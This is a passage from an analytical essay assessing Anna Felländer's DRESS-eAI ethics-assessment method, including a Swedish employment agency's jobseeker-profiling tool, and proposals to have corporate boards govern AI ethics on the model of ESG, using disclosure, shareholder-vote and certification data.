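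This system is very similar to the one in the first case study, and the two are probably the same. The main difference is that Berman counts 26 variables about the person, plus data about their postal area, while Felländer and colleagues count 64 features. Developers often turn one variable into several features, so both descriptions could fit the same model, or Berman may have studied a later version.

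If they do, Berman's findings cast doubt on one of the remedies. The agency sends jobseekers letters listing the factors that contributed most to a decision, but not how each one affected it. Berman's example is a 50-year-old, unemployed for two weeks, whom the system considers too near to the job market to need the programme. The letter might list age as a reason even though age had lowered the person's estimated chance of a job and so counted in favour of a place. The letters also omit the thresholds, which the agency adjusts partly to stay within its budget, so a jobseeker can be judged "too far away" because places are short and have no way of knowing it.

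Caseworkers' power to correct the system was also weaker in practice. Berman reports that the agency told them to follow the recommendation in most cases. To overrule a refusal, they had to contact a special working group, which some were reluctant to do because it rarely allowed exceptions. A questionnaire could record both explanations and human oversight as in place here, although neither helped jobseekers much in challenging a decision.

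De Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, studied the agency that runs the same tool. They found that managers lacked a thorough technical understanding of the tool and that pressure to save money often overshadowed ethical considerations and the involvement of jobseekers. They recommended giving jobseekers a part in decision-making. Neither study set out to evaluate DRESS-eAI, and the system might have been worse without it. But the method is meant to solve the problems of weak understanding among managers and too little contact with the people affected.

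The agency replaced the model in April 2023. In a report to the government, Arbetsförmedlingen (2023) says that several reviews had found room for improvement, citing an internal audit, a quality review of accuracy and equal treatment, and a study by the research institute IFAU. It does not cite an assessment by anch.AI. The agency tested whether the new model was calibrated for different groups, meaning, for example, that about 40% of the people in each group who are given a 40% chance of finding a job do find one. It reports good results with a few small deviations, and in a later document it reports no apparent systematic difference between women and men.

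These tests provide the kind of evidence that the first case study lacks. They do not establish that the tool treats groups equally, because a well-calibrated model can still make more mistakes about one group than another, and the published DRESS-eAI question gives unequal error rates as its example of what to test. The tests are also the agency's own. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* now describes the tool's recommendation as one part of an employment officer's overall assessment. The tool still uses data on gender, country of birth and disability, so equal treatment remains an open question.

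### How far to trust the results

Felländer and colleagues write that DRESS-eAI "has now proven to work". Their case studies show that large organisations can complete the process and that it can lead them to appoint people to deal with AI risks. But the studies have no control group, and an organisation that volunteers for an ethics assessment might have adopted a policy anyway, particularly after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

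The results also depend on what staff say about their own work. The authors warn that this can create a closed loop, in which mistaken answers seem to confirm that the method works. They collect comments from the organisations as a partial check, and advise having an outsider review the answers or several people answer the same questions. Felländer was less careful when she told Norstedts Juridik that anch.AI's platform offers "independent validation" of ethical AI, which an organisation's answers about itself cannot provide. Other researchers cannot check the paper's data, because the authors keep it private to protect the organisations that took part.

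All five authors list anch.AI as an affiliation, four of them alongside a university, and the company sells software based on the method. These affiliations appear on the first page, but the paper's declaration of no competing interests is hard to accept. The paper directs organisations with limited resources to a free version on anch.AI's website and lists "PR reports" among the uses of the data it collects. A commercial interest does not make the findings false, but it makes the missing outside evaluation more important.

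The paper acknowledges several other limits. DRESS-eAI is not a full audit and does not establish whether a system complies with the AI Act. It needs time from many departments and at least some experience with AI, which smaller organisations may not have.

The paper also does not test the link between ethical risk and business risk. Its introduction mentions AI systems that organisations shut down after "massive reputational losses", but neither case study estimates any money lost or saved. In the job-seeker case, the nine priority scenarios were severe because of the harm they could do to people and society. If the lender in the worked example used this method, it would therefore count the €3 million harm to rejected applicants that its own calculation left out.

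DRESS-eAI assesses how likely a harm is to happen, but the lender's costs depended on how likely the harm was to come to light. These probabilities can differ widely. The model might be rejecting creditworthy applicants every day with only a 2% chance that anyone outside the company would notice. A lender that wanted a financial case for the repair would have to find another way to estimate the chance of exposure and the fines and lost business that would follow.

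## Governing AI ethics from the boardroom, on the model of sustainability

In the lender's case, the credit department had a profit target and no reason to count what wrongly rejected applicants lost. Only somebody above it could change the target. That is why Felländer appeals to boards. In her 2018 essay, Felländer proposed a strategy in four steps:

1. **Make ethical principles a board topic.** Leaders identify the ethical choices in the company's AI, agree on one set of principles in the boardroom, and keep tracking and developing them.
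2. **Build capabilities.** Trained people from both the business and the technical side use AI, within ethical guidelines.
3. **Put safety first.** The company sets up governance systems and continuous monitoring before it pursues AI's "seductive gains".
4. **Communicate.** The company plans how to be open about its AI with staff and with outsiders.

The first step falls to directors and the other three mostly to managers. The essay suggests appointing an "AI Ethics Compliance Officer" but does not say what this person should report to the board, or what the board should do when principles and profits conflict. Felländer knew about such conflicts, since TBTech reports that in her 2021 talk she listed "profits vs values" among the trade-offs that companies should treat as critical to the business.

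Felländer proposes replacing AI's profit targets with sustainability targets, or combining the two, which are very different requests. A board that combines them has to decide how much profit to give up to prevent one wrongful rejection, and she doesn't suggest how.

By 2024, anch.AI was promising different benefits to each group of customers for its platform. Chief executives would gain a competitive edge through trust, compliance staff would get control of risks and protection from AI Act fines, product teams would have less bias, and technical teams would work faster with less redesign. The board, which sets the principles in the essay, would mainly read reports on "key risk indicators" for ethical and legal risks. Felländer has also been a director herself. Wallenius Wilhelmsen's *Anna Felländer* listed her as a member of the shipping company's board in 2024.

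### From CSR to ESG

Felländer's own comparison is with CSR. The announcement of anch.AI's platform on 22 March 2022, carried by ESG News, mentions coming EU reporting requirements for AI and ESG, but in the company's words rather than in its quotation from Felländer. In her interviews with Norstedts Juridik, Scandinavian MIND and Hyperight, she talks about pollution, responsibility and trust without mentioning ESG. A company biography, The Org's *Anna Felländer*, comes closest. It contrasts polluters, which angry consumers and regulators held to account, with technology companies, which nobody held to account.

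A company chooses its own commitments under CSR, whereas under ESG investors and regulators ask it for data. Czarnezki (2025), in *AI & ESG*, treats ESG mainly as a tool for disclosure and risk management. The weakness in Felländer's definition of sustainability was that a company could set its own test, and these outside demands for data make that harder.

But Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022) explain in *What about investors* that ESG investors look at non-financial matters mainly to limit risk and secure returns, rather than for ethical reasons. An analyst with this aim could ignore the €3 million that the lender's applicants lost, just as the lender did. EU sustainability reporting is broader, because companies must report their effects on people and the environment as well as the risks to themselves.

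Harrison, Mantoura and Meneer of Russell Reynolds, a firm that recruits executives and directors, draw the same analogy in *The Board's Role in AI and Sustainability*. They advise boards to use their experience of sustainability to govern AI. Directors would learn about the risks, bring AI into strategy discussions, oversee managers against agreed measures, and approve what the company discloses. Audits would check whether the company follows its AI principles, and the pay committee would reward senior technical leaders for responsible practice. Tying pay to practice in this way would give those leaders a reason to meet the kind of targets Felländer proposes. A 2024 article in Fortune also called for boards to go beyond legal compliance and treat AI governance as part of CSR or ESG.

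### Board ownership

Companies that report under the EU's sustainability rules have to describe their board's role in sustainability, but disclosing the board's role in AI is largely voluntary, and most companies don't do it. ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) examined 3,048 American companies and found that 8% disclosed board oversight of AI and 9% disclosed an AI policy.

Larger companies disclose more. ISS-Corporate found that 22% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that just over half of S&P 100 companies disclosed oversight, and fewer than a third also disclosed a formal policy. These figures are minimums, since some boards probably oversee AI without disclosing it.

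Few directors know AI well. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies cite AI experience for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022, but only 5% of all directors have such experience. Of these boards, 17% have a technology committee, while most companies have added AI to the work of an existing committee, usually audit.

Advisers disagree about how much technical knowledge directors need. Harrison and colleagues think oversight needs no deep technical knowledge and warn against appointing a director for a single issue. Ravasio, in *Adapting to AI Legislation*, argues that superficial knowledge is no longer enough and that directors may have to go into technical detail. The Swedish employment service's experience supports Ravasio's view, although it concerns managers rather than directors. A director does not need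 to know how to train a neural network, but has to know enough to ask how often it is wrong and which people it is wrong about.

There is little evidence here that board oversight changes what AI systems do. ISS Governance found 481 companies with an AI-skilled director but only 275 with an AI policy, so expertise on the board often does not lead even to a written rule. In the five sectors where both are most common, they tend to occur together. Skilled directors may push for policies, or companies that rely heavily on AI may want both. To find out whether boards protect anyone, researchers would have to compare error rates or complaints at similar companies with and without board oversight, not just count committees and policies.

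### Measurable indicators

A board can measure climate impact in tonnes of carbon dioxide. It can add up the emissions of several factories, compare the total with last year's and set a target. The harms in Felländer's list have no common unit, so a board cannot add together a refused loan, a leaked medical record and a false news story.

Minkkinen and colleagues note that researchers have measures of fairness for individual systems but few usable measures for a whole organisation. Some aims, such as privacy and transparency, also conflict, so a company can improve on one measure by getting worse on another.

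Suppose the lender uses ten AI systems and tells its board that it has tested nine for fairness. If the tenth is the credit-scoring model, the 90% figure hides the most serious risk. Directors would learn more from a few numbers about that model, such as its error rates for different groups, the number of complaints that customers won and the time staff spent correcting faults. The error rates would still be incomplete, because a lender can see which of its borrowers fail to repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Estimating wrongful rejections takes an experiment, such as lending to a random sample of people the model would refuse, which costs money.

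Felländer can borrow only part of the sustainability model, because boards can monitor AI with several specific measures but nobody has a figure for AI ethics comparable to carbon emissions for climate. Her plan to give AI new targets depends on such measures, since developers can only optimize an algorithm for a target expressed in numbers.

### Public reporting

The share of S&P 500 companies telling investors that AI is a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports that disclosure has also risen sharply among large European companies.

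Readers can learn little from these warnings about how a company governs its AI. In the year that 83% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a risk, only 22% disclosed board oversight of it. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of such warnings "inherently defensive". Facebook's settlement with the SEC shows why lawyers draft them carefully.

The warnings also mostly concern harm to the company. When The Conference Board surveyed 130 executives, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company, 33% named privacy and 27% named legal liability. A data breach hurts customers too, but the warnings could omit people the company turned away.

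Sustainability reporting is more developed than reporting on AI. Minkkinen and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 84% of the world's 250 largest companies used an outside framework for their reports. They also cite research showing that companies in the same industry still reported on different issues in incompatible ways. They want similar guidelines for AI, and the experience with sustainability suggests that these would have to specify which figures to report, not just which topics to cover.

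### Outside assurance

In 2018 Felländer wanted standards and certificates because some organisations used AI too bluntly while others were afraid to use it at all. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, comes close to what she wanted. Mishra (2025), in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, describes it as widely cited and potentially useful for complying with new laws.

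The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. An outside body can inspect the system and certify it. This is better than a company judging itself by its own principles, but the certificate covers the management system, not the results of each model. The lender could be certified while its scoring model still rejected creditworthy applicants, although regular monitoring should make the fault easier to find. The environmental standard ISO 14001 has the same limit, since a certified factory may still pollute heavily.

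The EU also requires companies to have an outsider check their sustainability reports. For AI, the word "audit" is unreliable, and Minkkinen and colleagues mention criticism of consultancies that use it loosely. A board that buys an AI audit should find out whether the auditor tested the system or only read documents and questionnaire answers.

### Pressure from investors

Minkkinen and colleagues interviewed five senior Finnish professionals, three in responsible investment and two who ran AI companies. All five said that the responsible use of AI was not yet an everyday topic for investors. One investor said people paid attention when something had gone wrong in public, by which time the harm had already happened. Five interviews cannot represent investors in general, and these took place before ChatGPT was released.

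Big investors have since taken more interest. Mishra mentions a coalition for ethical AI whose investors managed more than $8.5 trillion in early 2024. In *The Social Dimensions of Responsible AI Deployment*, the French asset manager Amundi describes harms such as discrimination in access to services as increasingly material. It advises investors to ask companies for evidence of human oversight, ongoing monitoring and ways for people to get redress.

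Shareholder support for AI proposals is low and has fallen. The 13 AI-related proposals on American ballots in the first half of 2026 won 7.8% support on average, down from 10.4% a year earlier, while climate proposals won 18.2% (Mishra, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, 2026). Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026.

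The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold most of the votes, which lowers these figures. Even so, a proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for AI, which is close to what Felländer wants, got only 3.7%. That is about 8% of the votes the founders didn't hold, assuming they cast their 52.9% against it and every other shareholder voted. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, suggests that investors were reluctant to overrule the board without a clear problem and may have thought audit committees already had too much to do. That is plausible, since investors can favour board oversight and still let the directors decide how to organise it.

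The most popular of these AI proposals, about how AI and data centres would affect Amazon's ability to meet its existing targets for greenhouse gas emissions, won 18.4% of the vote. Investors may find it easier to press a company on AI when they can hold it to a target it has already published. Similar proposals got only about 7% at Alphabet and Meta, but the founders' votes lower the percentage there.

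Shareholder votes don't measure the pressure that investors apply in private, and investors can also punish a company by selling its shares. Ceccarelli and Wang found that companies with poor ESG scores fell behind after ChatGPT's release, which is better evidence for Felländer's case than any of the votes.

### Weaknesses in the ESG model

ESG has problems of its own, and AI governance would inherit them. Rating agencies often disagree about the same company because, as Minkkinen and colleagues explain, they cover different issues, measure them differently and give them different weights. Weights alone can reverse a ranking. In this invented case, two agencies agree on every score for two lenders:

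| | Score for policies | Score for results | Agency A (70% policies, 30% results) | Agency B (30% policies, 70% results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 90 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Second lender | 50 | 80 | 59 | 71 |

Agency A prefers the first lender and Agency B the second. Their disagreement does no harm if the agencies publish their weights, because investors can choose the rating that matches what they care about. If they don't publish them, a company can advertise whichever rating is more favorable. The Stockholm School of Economics' *AI for sustainability* (2023) adds that inconsistent ratings leave managers unsure how to respond.

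The first lender also illustrates ethics-washing, the counterpart of greenwashing, in which a company publishes ethical principles but does little to apply them. One investor told Minkkinen and colleagues that when a company has accepted principles, "everyone believes that they are followed until proven otherwise". One of the AI executives thought the worst outcome would be investors ticking a box for published principles without asking whether anyone applied them. Felländer's fourth step, communication, is the easiest to imitate. Her third step, monitoring, is the remedy for ethics-washing, provided that outsiders can see some of the results.

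Political support for ESG has also weakened. The EU's 2022 sustainability reporting directive would have covered the lender in the worked example, which has a turnover of €500 million, regardless of how many people it employed. In December 2025 EU legislators agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, so the same lender would no longer have to report if it had 900 staff. Mishra counts 162 environmental and social proposals on US ballots by the end of June 2026, down from 389 two years earlier. Tying AI ethics to ESG therefore exposes it to opposition from people who may not object to fair algorithms.

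A board could keep ESG's useful practices, such as named responsibility, published measures and outside checks, without the label. These practices do not depend on ESG's popularity, and neither does the argument for having directors settle conflicts between one department's profit and the company's principles.

### Do clear rules help European companies compete?

Felländer's best reply to the retreat of ESG is that the law can do what voluntary pressure has not. She also thinks regulation is good for business. In 2021, according to TBTech, she predicted that EU regulation would give organisations in the region a competitive edge. More recently she has welcomed the clarity that the rules give startups, and she told Hyperight that the AI Act would not hamper innovation. The Center's research project at KTH similarly aimed to make Swedish organisations leaders in sustainable AI and so, as KTH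 puts it, strengthen the country's "competitive power".

An AI executive whom Minkkinen and colleagues interviewed made a related case. He expected responsible companies to win in the end, but only if common rules kept irresponsible ones from profiting by ignoring ethics. He also warned that the market might punish a company for being "too ethical".

His argument shows how common rules can make competition fairer, but not that they give Europe an advantage. As Mishra notes, the AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU when their AI affects the European market or people in it. An American lender operating in Sweden therefore has to meet the same requirements as a Swedish one. Outside Europe, the American company can skip them, so the Swedish company gains only if customers there will pay for proof of responsible AI or if other countries adopt similar rules. Its experience with compliance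 might then give it a head start.

Clarity also requires stable rules. A European startup that prepared early for the AI Act's high-risk duties has already paid for the work, while the postponement of those duties gives its slower competitors more time. Felländer's claim is about what happens to companies, so it could be tested against sales, investment and startup survival once the duties take effect.
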